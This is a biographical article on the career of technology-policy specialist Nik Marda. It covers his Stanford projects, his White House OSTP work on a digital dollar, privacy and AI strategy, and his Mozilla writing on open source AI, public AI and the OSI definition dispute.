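# Nik Marda: a career in technology and AI policy

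## Education and first work in technology policy, to 2021

Nik Marda is an American technology-policy specialist with degrees in computer science and political science. Under President Biden, he worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), first as a policy advisor in its National AI Initiative Office and then as chief of staff of its Technology Division. He then became technical lead for AI governance at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In May 2025 he announced that he was moving into electoral politics as campaign manager for Jake Johnson, a candidate for Congress in southern Minnesota. He has also taught as an adjunct lecturer at Northwestern and Brown, according to his biography page at the Knight First Amendment Institute.

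The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 within the Executive Office of the President, advises the US president on science and technology. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 provided for the National AI Initiative Office, a unit of OSTP that coordinated federal AI policy and research. OSTP's Technology Division handled technology policy more broadly during the Biden years.

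Much of Marda's work before he joined the government was called public interest technology, the use of technical skills in government and non-profit bodies for public benefit. The think tank New America did much to establish the term. It started a project on the subject with a fellowship program, described in its *Public Interest Technology* (2018), and its work later led to a university network, PIT-UN. The Siegel Family Endowment (2023) gave examples that included experts who raise questions about biased AI at congressional hearings, social workers who help design accessible services, and researchers who trace the harm social media does to young people. Annie Zhu, a co-president of Stanford's student group for the field, emphasized how technologists work rather than who employs them. In *Public Interest Tech*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, she spoke of technologists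 "trying to be more mindful about their work", especially toward communities that technology has harmed.

In an interview for New America's *Building a Community of PIT Student Leaders* (2021), Marda, then still a student, said that the field of public interest technology (PIT) had not settled on a clear definition. This made it harder, he said, to stop organizations outside the field from using the label as "ethics washing". He proposed that universities work out definitions together.

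### Degrees, thesis and a paper on teams

Marda comes from Rochester, Minnesota, where Johnson was one of his high school teachers. While still at school, he founded a program that taught extra mathematics to underserved middle school students. The Stanford Tech History Project's *Nik Marda ’21* lists a B.A. in political science with honors, a minor in mathematics and an M.S. in computer science from Stanford. He studied for both degrees at once through a "co-term" arrangement, which lets undergraduates begin a master's early, and specialized in artificial intelligence within computer science. He also spent a quarter in Oxford studying data ethics.

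He had first meant to work for a large technology company. He told The Stanford Daily (*Nik Marda ’21 named 2020 Truman Scholar*, 2020) that he changed his mind after watching Congress question Mark Zuckerberg over Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He concluded that elected officials "did not have the technical expertise needed" to regulate such companies, and that he should take his own technical skills into public service.

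Marda won a Truman Scholarship in April 2020. The scholarship gives college juniors who intend to enter public service $30,000 toward graduate study, and 62 of more than 750 nominees received it that year, according to Stanford News' *Two Stanford students named Truman Scholars* (2020). Marda said he would use the money to study law and policy, looking at how governments had harnessed and regulated earlier technologies, and would then apply what he learned to American regulation of AI. He went on to work on AI regulation, but apparently without earning a law degree, judging by his later biographies. The one at the Knight First Amendment Institute lists only his two Stanford degrees.

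For his honors thesis, he used machine learning to study the impact of money on politics, with the political scientist Adam Bonica as his adviser. Stanford News described the thesis when he was a junior, about a year before he finished, so the article gives its subject and method but no results.

His one research paper from these years is much better documented, and it is about teamwork rather than policy. *Did It Have To End This Way?* (Whiting, Blaising et al., 2019) examines whether a team that falls apart was bound to do so because of who was in it, or whether the same people might have got along if their collaboration had unfolded differently. Marda was fifth of the seven authors. The last was Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist who later advised one of Marda's student projects.

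Whiting and colleagues studied what they called "team fracture", a loss of viability so severe that the team no longer wants to work together. This is hard to study because researchers ordinarily can't run the same team twice, since the members remember the first time. Whiting and colleagues therefore designed an online experiment that brought a team back together without its members realizing they had already met. Participants worked through a series of tasks in several teams, one of which was a repeat, and privately blacklisted any team they would not want to join again. A team counted as fractured if at least half its members blacklisted it.

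The answer depended on the task. On a creative task, the repeated teams switched between fracturing and holding together about as often as expected by chance. They replayed their earlier dynamics and rarely changed their outcome on two other tasks: a "cognitive conflict" task, in which members have to reconcile differing views, and an "intellective" task, which has a correct answer. Whiting and colleagues concluded that for some kinds of work, the first moments of a collaboration strongly influence whether it survives, and that anyone hoping to build lasting teams should intervene then.

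*Did It Have to End This Way?* (2021), the book-chapter version, also reports that the main findings stayed consistent when the threshold for counting a team as fractured was set at 25% or 75% of votes. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They worked in short-lived teams of strangers, so the finding may not apply to offices or government agencies.

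### The Public Interest Tech Lab and the Tech History Project

As a student, Marda co-founded the Stanford Open Data Project with the student newspaper, edited for the *Stanford Technology Law Review*, and was co-director of technology for Stanford in Government. His largest commitment was the Stanford Public Interest Tech Lab (PIT Lab), which he led with its founder, Constanza Hasselmann.

Hasselmann had started the lab in 2019 because she saw no place on campus where students outside engineering and computer science could discuss technology and society. Despite its name, it was a student organization, under the law school's Legal Design Lab. By September 2020, more than 60 undergraduates were working on about ten projects, Marda told The Stanford Daily (*Lauren Chambers calls on data scientists to use work to promote government*, 2020). Some studied the influence of big technology companies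 on campus, others tried to add new classes to the curriculum, and others worked on policy with think tanks.

The Stanford PIT Lab says it began a study with New America in the 2020–21 academic year of inequities in a public benefit program. The lab also published a piece on the obstacles facing women and people of color in the technology industry, and helped stage a public debate on whether government should use algorithms more in its decisions. The record does not link Marda by name to any of these projects.

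A survey of more than 900 randomly selected Stanford undergraduates had found that "building skills" and "career growth" were the top two reasons students gave for going into private-sector technology. Marda told New America that if the pattern held elsewhere, colleges should offer more mentoring and networking around public interest work, so that students could see how such jobs would advance their careers too. The survey identified what students wanted from a job, but it did not test whether mentoring would change where they went to work, and public employers may offer less of what they wanted. The lab also scheduled a two-day conference, on April 30 and May 1, 2021, to build community among student leaders in the field.

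On April 26, days before the conference, Marda and Julia Ingram, a former editor-in-chief of The Stanford Daily, released the report of the Stanford Tech History Project. The project set out to document how technology at Stanford had changed since 2010. It covered ten areas, from curricula and recruitment to funding and ethics, each led by a student who knew the area, according to the project. As directors, Marda and Ingram convened the 13 student leaders and coordinated the work, which involved more than 60 students, took nine months and produced 370 pages. Bernstein, one of three faculty advisers, called his contribution "minuscule" beside that of the students who organized the project.

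The team analyzed more than 50 datasets, interviewed over 80 people and ran two surveys that together reached over 1,000 undergraduates. Stanford Tech History Project's *Final Report* (2021), the announcement that accompanied the release, summarizes the findings:

- Student interest in computer science grew rapidly over the decade, and so did recruitment for technology jobs.
- Diversity increased among computer science students, especially for women, but less so among the faculty.
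- A grassroots startup culture became more institutional.
- Ethics and the social effects of technology drew more attention across the university.
- Close ties with Silicon Valley caused growing concern, and a lack of transparency kept the students from examining many potential conflicts of interest.

More than 40 recommendations followed, aimed at maintaining Stanford's standing in innovation and engineering, increasing diversity and inclusion, and getting more technology built with ethics and the public interest in mind.

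Among its recommendations, the project asked the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), the university's main AI policy and research center, to publish a list of its donors. HAI was by then more than a year past its own deadline for doing so, and the students had asked repeatedly. The Stanford Daily reported that HAI published the list within hours of the report's release. Marda said that some organizations had already taken the project's recommendations into consideration. HAI denied any connection and said the list went up before it knew the report was out. The timing suggests that the report played a part, but the earlier requests may have mattered as much, and no public evidence settles the question. The newspaper had ties to the project, since both of the project's directors had written for it.

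### First policy posts

Marda's early policy jobs were internships, a fellowship and short consulting engagements, most of them fitted around his degrees. In one of the first, he was a legislative intern for Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, working on consumer protection and technology policy. The two Stanford articles that mention the internship don't give its dates, but both place it before April 2020.

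In the summer of 2019, Marda worked at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, on a Civic Digital Fellowship. The program places students in federal agencies and is run by Coding it Forward, a non-profit run by and for early-career technologists. NIH says its fellows work on projects that improve how the agency manages its programs and administration. Marda was one of more than 50 fellows that year and worked in product management, which involves deciding what software should do more than writing it. He told Dodell, in *Meet the 2019 Fellows*, that he was proud to join "a real movement to bring more young technologists into the public sector". Stanford News later reported that he had built products for one of the most popular federal websites, but did not name the site.

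That same summer he led a team that wrote a proposal to increase the number of young technologists in the federal government. It went to the National Commission on Military, National, and Public Service, an 11-member body that Congress had set up to review the military draft system and find ways to get more Americans into service. Both Stanford articles report that the commission acknowledged his work, but it is hard to judge how much influence this implies. The commission consulted over 530 organizations and received more than 4,300 public comments, according to its *Inspired to Serve* (2020), and acknowledging his work does not mean that it adopted the proposal.

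By April 2020 he was an intern at the Tech Talent Project, a Washington organization that aims to help the US government "recruit modern technical leaders", according to the Civic Tech Field Guide. He worked with former government officials on technical leadership and capacity across federal agencies. The work addressed a problem in the executive branch similar to the one he had seen in Congress during the Zuckerberg hearings.

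Marda probably worked next for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), whose task, according to *The Final Report*, was to recommend to the president and Congress how the United States should advance AI for national security and defense. His biographies say that he assisted the commission with AI ethics. NSCAI's *Staff List* doesn't give his subject, but it includes a "Nikhil Marda" among the interns, almost certainly the same person. No source dates the internship. The middle of 2020 or soon after is a reasonable guess, because the detailed Stanford News profile of April 2020 leaves it out and the biography he gave the Tech History Project, which began that August, includes it. That biography also puts him on an advisory board for Foretell, a forecasting project at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

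The only evidence for the last two engagements is in Marda's own biographies, IAPP's *Nik Marda*, on the site of a professional association for privacy and AI governance, and Social Science Research Council's *Nik Marda*, from his time at Mozilla. According to both, he helped the Biden-Harris transition team with "tech strategy and delivery" and consulted on technology policy for Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation. The transition work would have been around the winter of 2020–21, before the new administration took office, when he was still a student. Both biographies place the consulting before his post at the National AI Initiative Office, but neither gives a date or names anything he produced. The two descriptions match almost word for word, so they amount to a single account.

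## At the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy

Marda joined OSTP between spring 2021, when he was still a student, and September 2022, when his name appeared on a White House website post. His biographies don't give a starting date. He began as a policy advisor in the National AI Initiative Office, where he focused on "responsible governance for AI and digital assets", according to the biography he gave IAPP. He then became chief of staff of OSTP's Technology Division. An OSTP staff list (2023) shows him in that role on October 2, 2023, his last confirmed date in government. He later left for Mozilla.

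A division's chief of staff usually helps its head run it by coordinating staff, keeping projects on schedule and preparing announcements. Marda "planned and oversaw the launch" of several federal initiatives on AI, privacy and digital assets, according to his Social Science Research Council biography, which comes closest to describing what he did in the job. The chief of staff for OSTP as a whole was Asad Ramzanali, who took over in November 2022, according to OSTP's *Office of Science and Technology Policy Announces New Chief of Staff* (2022).

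Five other people on the 2023 staff list were division chiefs of staff, and three of them also held a policy title. Laura Petes, for example, was both the Climate and Environment Division's chief of staff and an assistant director responsible for climate resilience. Marda had no second title, which suggests that by then he mostly managed policy work rather than having his own policy area. He may therefore have overseen the launch of policies that other people wrote.

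### A digital dollar

Marda's only known byline from his time in government is on a post about a digital dollar. In March 2022, President Biden signed Executive Order 14067, which set out a government-wide approach to "digital assets", the US government's term for cryptocurrencies, stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value) and any digital currency that a central bank might issue. It also required OSTP to evaluate the technical options for a US central bank digital currency (CBDC). A CBDC would be a digital form of the dollar and, like banknotes, a direct liability of the central bank, whereas money in an ordinary bank account is a liability of the commercial bank.

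OSTP published its evaluation on September 16, 2022. Alondra Nelson, Alexander Macgillivray and Marda introduced it the same day in *Technical Possibilities for a U.S. Central Bank Digital Currency*, on the White House website. Nelson was then head of OSTP, Macgillivray was principal deputy US chief technology officer, and Marda was a policy advisor.

The three mostly summarized the evaluation in the post, but they also argued that it is hard to judge a CBDC without being precise about its design, because the benefits and risks depend on it. They added that a CBDC would be a large government technology project as well as a form of money, so technical experts would have to work closely with experts in payments. This resembles Marda's view as a student that policymakers needed more technical expertise, though it's impossible to tell who contributed what to the post.

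OSTP published *Technical Evaluation for a U.S. Central Bank Digital Currency System* (2022) under the office's name. The evaluation compares the two extremes of each of 18 design choices, while acknowledging that a real system might combine them.

| Category | Design choices |
|---|---|
| Participants | Whether payments pass through intermediaries; how well the system connects to other payment systems |
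| Governance | Who runs the system; tiers of access; privacy of users' identities; how to put right mistakes and fraud |
| Security | Cryptography; secure hardware |
| Transactions | Signatures; privacy of payments; offline payments; programmable payments |
| Data | How the system represents money; how much payment history it keeps |
| Adjustments | Whether all units are interchangeable; limits on holdings; adjustments to transactions; adjustments to balances |

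OSTP largely settled one of these choices, who runs the system, before it began the analysis. Trusted entities manage a "permissioned" system, while a network of participants manages a "permissionless" one such as Bitcoin. Because a CBDC already has a trusted entity, the central bank, OSTP saw little reason to take on the technical complexity of a permissionless design, though it acknowledged that the technology might improve.

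The choice about intermediaries was more open. If people could pay each other directly, as they do with cash, no bank would need to know about the payment. That could protect privacy and reduce fees. But American law places anti-money-laundering duties on financial intermediaries, so those rules would be harder to enforce without intermediaries. Banks could also lose business. And if the system recorded direct payments on a public ledger, outsiders might track users more easily than in a well-built system with intermediaries.

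Intermediaries could also handle customer service, fraud and disputes, and they needn't all be banks. OSTP suggested that pharmacies, grocery stores, libraries or post offices might take on some functions, such as setting up accounts, which could help people who have trouble accessing banks. But intermediaries might charge high fees, and one with poor cybersecurity could endanger the whole system. To create more competition, OSTP also raised the possibility of letting people act as their own intermediaries, much as they can run their own email servers.

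Connecting a CBDC to other payment systems involved a similar trade-off. Links to foreign systems could make it cheaper and faster to send money abroad, but would also give attackers more ways in. Americans could lose some of their privacy protections if the foreign system had different standards.

OSTP judged the options against policy objectives that agencies had developed under the leadership of the National Economic Council and the National Security Council. These included preserving cash, allowing offline payments, collecting only strictly necessary data and helping the authorities detect illicit finance. OSTP acknowledged that some objectives might conflict, but it didn't rank them, and it took no position on whether the United States should issue a CBDC. Policymakers can therefore use the evaluation to understand the choices, but not to decide how much privacy to give up for better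 law enforcement.

As preparation, OSTP recommended that the Federal Reserve continue its own experiments, that the government expand its technical capacity and expertise, and that OSTP and the National Science Foundation (NSF) develop a national research agenda for digital assets.

The research agenda led to Marda's next documented work. According to NITRD, the federal program that coordinates research on computing and networking, OSTP told it in October 2022 to set up a committee to write the agenda. OSTP and NSF co-chaired the committee. When it sought public comments in January 2023, OSTP's *Request for Information; Digital Assets Research and Development* (2023) listed Marda as one of three contacts for questions. The committee wanted to hear about promising uses of digital assets, the harms they cause and the research that the government should fund. It encouraged anyone proposing a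 use to answer a standard objection to blockchain projects by explaining why a traditional database wouldn't do.

More than 100 responses came in. The committee then set out four broad objectives in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Objectives for Digital Assets Research and Development* (2023): improve the underlying technology, make digital assets more secure and private, support a potential CBDC, and advance equity. It published them in March, the month comments closed, so it had at most four weeks to consider the last responses. It described the objectives as a first step, with the full agenda to follow.

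Neither document names this committee's chairs. Marda was one of the contacts, so he may have been OSTP's co-chair, but the contact for such a request was not always a chair, as OSTP's work on privacy shows.

### Privacy and civic technology

OSTP's privacy work in these years included promoting ways to analyze sensitive data without exposing it. One method, federated learning, trains an AI model on data that stays where it is, so hospitals could build a model together without sharing patients' scans. Another, differential privacy, adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person.

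OSTP's *Request for Information on Advancing Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2022) attributed the low adoption of these technologies to cost, limited expertise, perceived risks and the need for more research. OSTP issued the request partly on behalf of the National AI Initiative Office, where Marda was a policy advisor, but the contact was Jeri Hessman, from the office that coordinates federal computing research.

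A national strategy followed on March 30, 2023, during the Summit for Democracy, according to MeriTalk's *OSTP Unveils Strategy to Advance Data Privacy Tech*. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategy to Advance Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing and Analytics* (2023) called for clearer guidance on how existing law applies, more research, trials within federal agencies, technical standards, training and international cooperation. Marda is not listed among the four co-chairs, the writing team of eight or the other members of the committee that produced it. Hessman is listed as a member but not as a co-chair or writer.

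Marda's biographies nevertheless credit him with work on privacy. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, he "launched federal initiatives on privacy, digital assets, and civic tech". The Social Science Research Council more modestly describes him as planning and overseeing launches, which is easier to reconcile with the official documents. He could have helped release the March 2023 strategy without writing any of it, or he could have worked on a different privacy initiative, since neither biography names one.

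Only the Knight biography credits Marda with work on civic technology, and it names no specific initiative. The term usually means technology that helps people deal with government or take part in public life.

### The AI Bill of Rights and the national AI strategy

Apolitical's *The Government AI 100* (2025), a list compiled by a learning network for public servants, credits Marda with a "key role" in federal efforts that included the creation of the AI Bill of Rights. OSTP published this document, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in October 2022 as a set of non-binding principles to protect the public from harmful automated systems. Marda was a policy advisor at OSTP only weeks before its publication. The Social Science Research Council also says he worked in that post on stronger guardrails for AI, especially to protect civil and human rights. But Apolitical doesn't explain what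 he did, and his other biographies don't mention the Blueprint. He probably contributed to it, but it's less certain that his role was key.

Apolitical and the Knight biography also credit him with chairing the committee that developed the government's AI strategy. Official documents support part of this. OSTP's *Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (May 2023) announced that the administration was developing a National AI Strategy and invited comments until July 7. It directed questions to Marda at an email address for the strategy, so he clearly played a central part in the consultation. But it doesn't mention a committee, and Stacy Murphy, OSTP's operations manager, signed it. The committee's formal name and membership remain unknown. Apolitical's entry adds little independent support, since it may well draw on Marda's own account.

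The request put 29 questions to the public. The last simply invited other comments, and the rest came under five headings:

- **Rights, safety and national security.** OSTP asked whether registration, certification or licensing might reduce the risks of AI, and how existing federal guidance could apply to large language models. It also asked how AI could find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and help to fix them.
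- **Equity and civil rights.** These questions dealt with discrimination in areas such as hiring and health, the effects of AI on minors and people with disabilities, and laws on sexualized content that people generate without the subject's consent.
- **Democracy.** OSTP wanted to know how to respond to the effects of AI-generated content on elections and education, and how AI could improve people's interactions with government.
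- **The economy and jobs.** Topics included worker protection, training and how to ensure enough competition among companies selling advanced AI.
- **Public services.** OSTP asked how agencies could share expertise and how the government could make sure that the AI it buys protects people's rights and safety.

Research and development got less attention because OSTP had recently consulted the public about it separately.

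On October 30, 2023, less than four months after comments closed, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. It also instructed agencies on civil rights, workers, competition and the government's own use of AI, which the request had also covered. No separate National AI Strategy appears to have come out under that name.

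The comments may have influenced the order. The White House had announced that the request would support its "ongoing effort" to develop a comprehensive AI strategy, as quoted in *OSTP RFI*, a page by the AI policy advocacy group CAIDP. But two documents from the same administration on the same subject would likely overlap anyway. Marda's biographies don't credit him with any part in the order, and he would probably have mentioned a major role in such a prominent order.

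### A conference talk and a list of 100

While he was chief of staff, Marda spoke at an IAPP conference, AI Governance Global 2023, in a session called "AI Law and Policy in the U.S.: Where We're Headed". IAPP lists him as a speaker but does not describe what he said.

Marda was named to the Government AI 100 after he had left the government. Apolitical first published the list in 2025 and released an updated version on January 19, 2026 (Apolitical, 2026). For the first edition, it gathered nearly 400 names through its own research and nominations. It scored the candidates on their contributions, their influence on how governments adopt and regulate AI, and their status as public servants. Three outside experts then reviewed the shortlist.

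Apolitical listed Marda under "AI capacity and capability-building", although most of the work it cites is on strategy and governance, including research he published at Mozilla. The listing is good evidence that people in the field thought well of him, but weaker evidence for the roles it attributes to him, because Apolitical gives no sources for them.

### After January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he ordered a new AI action plan, which the White House published in July. In April, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sought ideas, on OSTP's behalf, for how the previous administration's AI research plan could be "rewritten". In September, OSTP asked the public which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" the development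 and adoption of AI. Two years earlier, with Marda as the contact, it had asked what kinds of oversight would help reduce AI's risks.

Work on a digital dollar ended on January 23, 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14178, which revoked Biden's order on digital assets and barred federal agencies from establishing, issuing or promoting a central bank digital currency (CBDC). The ban ruled out one of the four research objectives from March 2023, support for a potential CBDC.

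The new administration favored private digital assets instead. Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins, and in July 2025 the White House published a report on digital asset policy. The report criticized the "regulatory overreach" of the previous administration, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the White House digital assets report*. James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, told ABC News (2025) that the report was "an unusually strong endorsement of digital assets".

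The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was never binding, so it imposed no legal requirements that could be revoked. It is less clear what became of the privacy strategy. It relied on OSTP and the National Economic Council to coordinate the agencies that would carry it out, so it could lapse without anyone formally withdrawing it.

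## Technical lead for AI governance at Mozilla, to spring 2025

Marda moved from the White House to Mozilla around the end of 2023. He held his post at OSTP until "late last year", according to Tech Brew's *Mozilla wants to start a conversation about who controls AI* (2024). By February 22, 2024, he was listed as an author of a Mozilla report.

Mozilla is a group of organizations under a non-profit foundation. It is best known for Firefox, the open source browser it created when Microsoft was close to monopolizing the browser market. It also has an AI company, Mozilla.ai, and a venture fund. Mozilla campaigns against the power of large technology companies, but its biggest source of revenue is one of them, Google, as Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, acknowledged in Axios' *How Mozilla is adapting to the AI age*.

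Marda's known output at Mozilla is policy writing rather than software, despite his title of technical lead. The Social Science Research Council describes his subject as how open source AI and public infrastructure could make it easier to build and use AI in the public interest. Open source AI is AI that anyone may use, study, modify and share. People disagreed about which parts of a system a developer must release for it to count as open source, and two of Marda's publications address that question.

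### A progress report on trustworthy AI

In 2020, Mozilla published a paper proposing four ways to make AI more trustworthy. *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* (Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, 2024) reviewed what had happened since. Marda was one of its five authors. The 18 other contributors included Alondra Nelson, the former head of OSTP, with whom he had written about a digital dollar.

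The review found some progress in each of the four areas, and a good deal left to do:

- **Development norms:** More women and people from underrepresented groups were influencing how companies build AI. But the industry was still mostly white and male, and Google and Meta had cut spending on diversity in 2023.
- **Products:** Developers had released hundreds of open models. These were still hard to use and hard to trust, and few organizations could afford to train a large one, which took thousands of chips costing up to $30,000 each.
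- **Consumer awareness:** The public had grown more skeptical, and Hollywood writers and actors had won limits on AI in their 2023 contracts. Few mainstream products gave people any real choice over how they used AI.
- **Regulation:** The European Union's AI Act and Biden's executive order showed that governments took the matter seriously, but the technology was moving faster than the rules.

Surman and colleagues thought the biggest change for the worse was that AI had become more closed. Leading companies had stopped publishing their research and now sold access to models that outsiders couldn't inspect. This changed Mozilla's position. In its 2020 paper, Mozilla's goals were agency, meaning people's control over their experience online, and accountability for companies that cause harm. By 2024 it believed that both depended on open source and on a market that new companies could enter.

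Surman and colleagues admitted that openness doesn't make a model safe. Their example was Mistral 7B, which a French startup released in September 2023 without content filters, so users could get it to give instructions for making bombs or harming themselves. The startup's founder answered that safety was the job of whoever builds an application on the model.

Mozilla was not a neutral judge of progress, because many of the successes in the review were its own, including the $30 million it had put into Mozilla.ai and the $4 million its venture fund had invested in startups. It published the review as version 0.9 and asked for comments.

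### Openness, component by component

The review also announced a series of workshops with Columbia University on what "open" should mean for AI. The first, in February 2024, brought together more than 40 researchers and practitioners and led to a paper that May, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024). A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Marda is one of the paper's 16 authors and is listed with Mozilla as his affiliation. His name comes 14th, but most of the names after the first three are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

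The paper starts from the difficulty of applying the idea of open source to AI. A programmer who has the source code of ordinary software can change it, but an AI model has no obvious equivalent to source code. Its behavior comes from its weights, the numbers that training produces, and those come from the training data and code. Someone who has only the weights can adapt the model, but can't easily remove a piece of fraudulent data from it without retraining it.

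Basdevant and colleagues therefore divided a model into three kinds of component, each of which a developer can release or withhold separately:

| Component | What it includes | What others can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Text for the initial training, examples for specific tasks, human ratings of answers, test questions | Look for bias and hateful content; see how the developer shaped the model's behavior; check test results |
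| Code | Programs for filtering data, training, testing and running the model | Retrain the model on other data; reproduce results; run it more cheaply |
| Weights | The finished model, snapshots saved during training, adapted and compressed versions | Adapt the model to new tasks and languages; study its internal workings |

To turn a model into a chatbot, a developer adds an interface, hidden instructions and perhaps a content filter, and runs it all on particular chips and software. Basdevant and colleagues counted these layers as part of the AI system, which can be more or less open than the model inside it. Documentation, safeguards and licenses can apply to any component.

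The framework can be used to show that a company has released a model's weights but withheld its data. It sets no threshold for calling the model open source. The group deliberately left that out because it wanted to help others write definitions.

The paper is less convincing on safety. It argues that nobody can judge a model's safety apart from the setting where people use it, so safeguards belong to the whole system. That is reasonable for a company running its own chatbot, but once the weights can be downloaded, anyone can build a system without the safeguards. Basdevant and colleagues said they hoped to do more on safety, and a second convening took up the subject. Marda is again a named author for Mozilla in its proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which came out that June, after he had announced his move to the campaign.

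### Public AI

Marda's most substantial work at Mozilla was probably *Public AI: Making AI Work for Everyone, by Everyone*, which Mozilla published on September 30, 2024. He wrote it with Jasmine Sun and Surman. His name comes first, which could simply be alphabetical order, but he also explained the paper to the press.

The Mozilla Foundation's *Public AI* argues that AI had few public versions, unlike transport, which has buses as well as cars, and television, which has public as well as commercial channels. It says that a market left to itself will favor profitable applications and neglect others that are valuable to society, such as detecting illegal mines or helping citizens deliberate. Public AI is Mozilla's name for an ecosystem that would fill this gap. The Decoder's *Mozilla wants to build an AI ecosystem that serves the public good* summarizes its three parts. "Public goods" are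 resources open to everyone, from computing power and data to finished models. "Public orientation" means building around the needs of people and communities, especially those the market overlooks. "Public use" means prioritizing applications that serve the public interest.

One of the paper's examples was the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, a Biden administration program that gave researchers computing power and data. The computing power works as a public good, because researchers can use it without paying what a company would. The program is also publicly oriented, because it serves people excluded by the cost of AI. Whether it leads to public use depends on what the researchers do with it. But the pilot was only a start, because it relied on companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia for some of its resources, and Marda and his co-authors wanted public infrastructure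 that didn't depend on the generosity of large AI companies.

The paper had recommendations for six groups:

- Developers should work together on open infrastructure and build alternatives that can compete with private AI.
- Policymakers should fund open infrastructure and research, favor public AI when the government buys technology, enforce antitrust law and protect workers throughout the industry.
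- Academics should study the gaps in public AI.
- Civil society groups should support applications for public use, and philanthropies should pay for them.
- Companies should release models and tools as open source.
- The public should suggest uses and try the products.

"There's a role for everyone to play," Marda told Tech Brew. He also said his time at the White House had shaped the paper, because people there started from a public problem and then asked how AI could help.

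Money is the obvious difficulty. Mozilla's launch post, *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024), reported that non-profit labs had put nearly $1 billion into open source AI, while hundreds of billions were going into private AI. The public side was spending less than 1% as much. That might be enough to build tools for uses that companies neglect, which often need only a modest model, but it is very unlikely to be enough for models that compete with the best private ones, which the post also called for. Mozilla wanted the whole ecosystem to be "a meaningful counterweight" to private AI, and only governments could plausibly pay for one on that scale.

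An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, drew on the paper in its recommendations for Europe. The essay added that governments should attach conditions to their funding, such as open licenses and public oversight, because the money could otherwise strengthen the large companies that public AI is supposed to counterbalance.

### The dispute over training data

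In August 2024, Mozilla's *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI* (2024) endorsed a draft definition of open source AI from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has maintained the standard definition of open source software since 1998. Marda is credited as one of the piece's three authors. The final version of the AI definition followed in October, and OSI's list of endorsers includes Ayah Bdeir, another of Mozilla's authors on the February review.

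Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a developer must release three things:

- **Code:** the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data.
- **Parameters:** the model's weights and other settings.
- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This includes where the data came from and how the developer selected it.

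The definition doesn't require developers to release the data itself. Sam Johnston objected that this betrayed Mozilla's principles. In *A Forgotten Manifesto*, Johnston (2024) argued that without the data nobody can verify whether a model is fair or secure, and people are less able to study and modify it, two of the freedoms the definition is meant to guarantee.

Marda and his co-authors had anticipated the complaint, arguing that sharing full datasets is often difficult in practice and that requiring it would disqualify much AI that is otherwise open. They preferred to make open datasets more common, which Mozilla was working on with EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. A supporter quoted in the Open Source Initiative's release announcement went further, warning against a "gold standard that will not actually be met by any model builder".

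That last claim is wrong. As Basdevant and colleagues had noted months earlier, the Allen Institute for AI released its OLMo models with their full datasets, and EleutherAI gave researchers the tools to reconstruct exactly what its Pythia models had trained on. The better reply is that some data, such as medical records, can't lawfully or safely be published, and a strict rule would exclude any model trained on it. Johnston is still right about what is lost, because the Columbia framework itself lists the study of bias as a reason to open datasets, and a description of the data is a poor substitute for that. EleutherAI met the higher standard but still endorsed the definition, so it didn't think that standard should be compulsory.

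The definition excludes many models that companies advertise as open source. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, doesn't qualify if the developer keeps the training code or information about the training data secret. Marda and his co-authors gave Meta's Llama 3 as an example of an "open-ish" model promoted as open source. Six months earlier, the February review had listed Llama among "open source" models, so Mozilla's use of the term had become stricter.

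### The statement on bias and other appearances

On March 21, 2025, Marda posted on Bluesky about *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, a statement researchers were releasing that day. It claims that AI can exacerbate bias and discrimination, and that governments need to set rules to identify and reduce the harm. A great deal of research supports the first claim, which is empirical. Research also supports the second but can't settle it, because it is a judgment about policy. The signatories acknowledged that solutions were still debated.

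The statement also stressed that concern about bias had been bipartisan. Its notes point out that the first Trump administration made fairness and non-discrimination a principle for regulating AI in 2020. But in March 2025, under the second Trump administration, the government's standards institute told scientists working with its AI safety institute to remove mentions of "AI fairness", according to a Wired report cited by Hendrix (2025) in *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*.

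Marda wrote that over 100 researchers backed the statement, and the number of signatories later passed 200. They include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Alondra Nelson. Every signatory had an academic affiliation or a doctorate. Marda qualified through his teaching and signed as an adjunct lecturer at Northwestern, not for Mozilla.

There is no evidence that Marda helped organize the statement. Nathan Matias, a Cornell professor, told Hendrix that "we crafted this letter" as a resource for people such as grant reviewers and those advising state legislatures, but he didn't say who else was involved. Marda's post describes the researchers in the third person, which fits someone who signed and publicized the statement better than someone who organized it.

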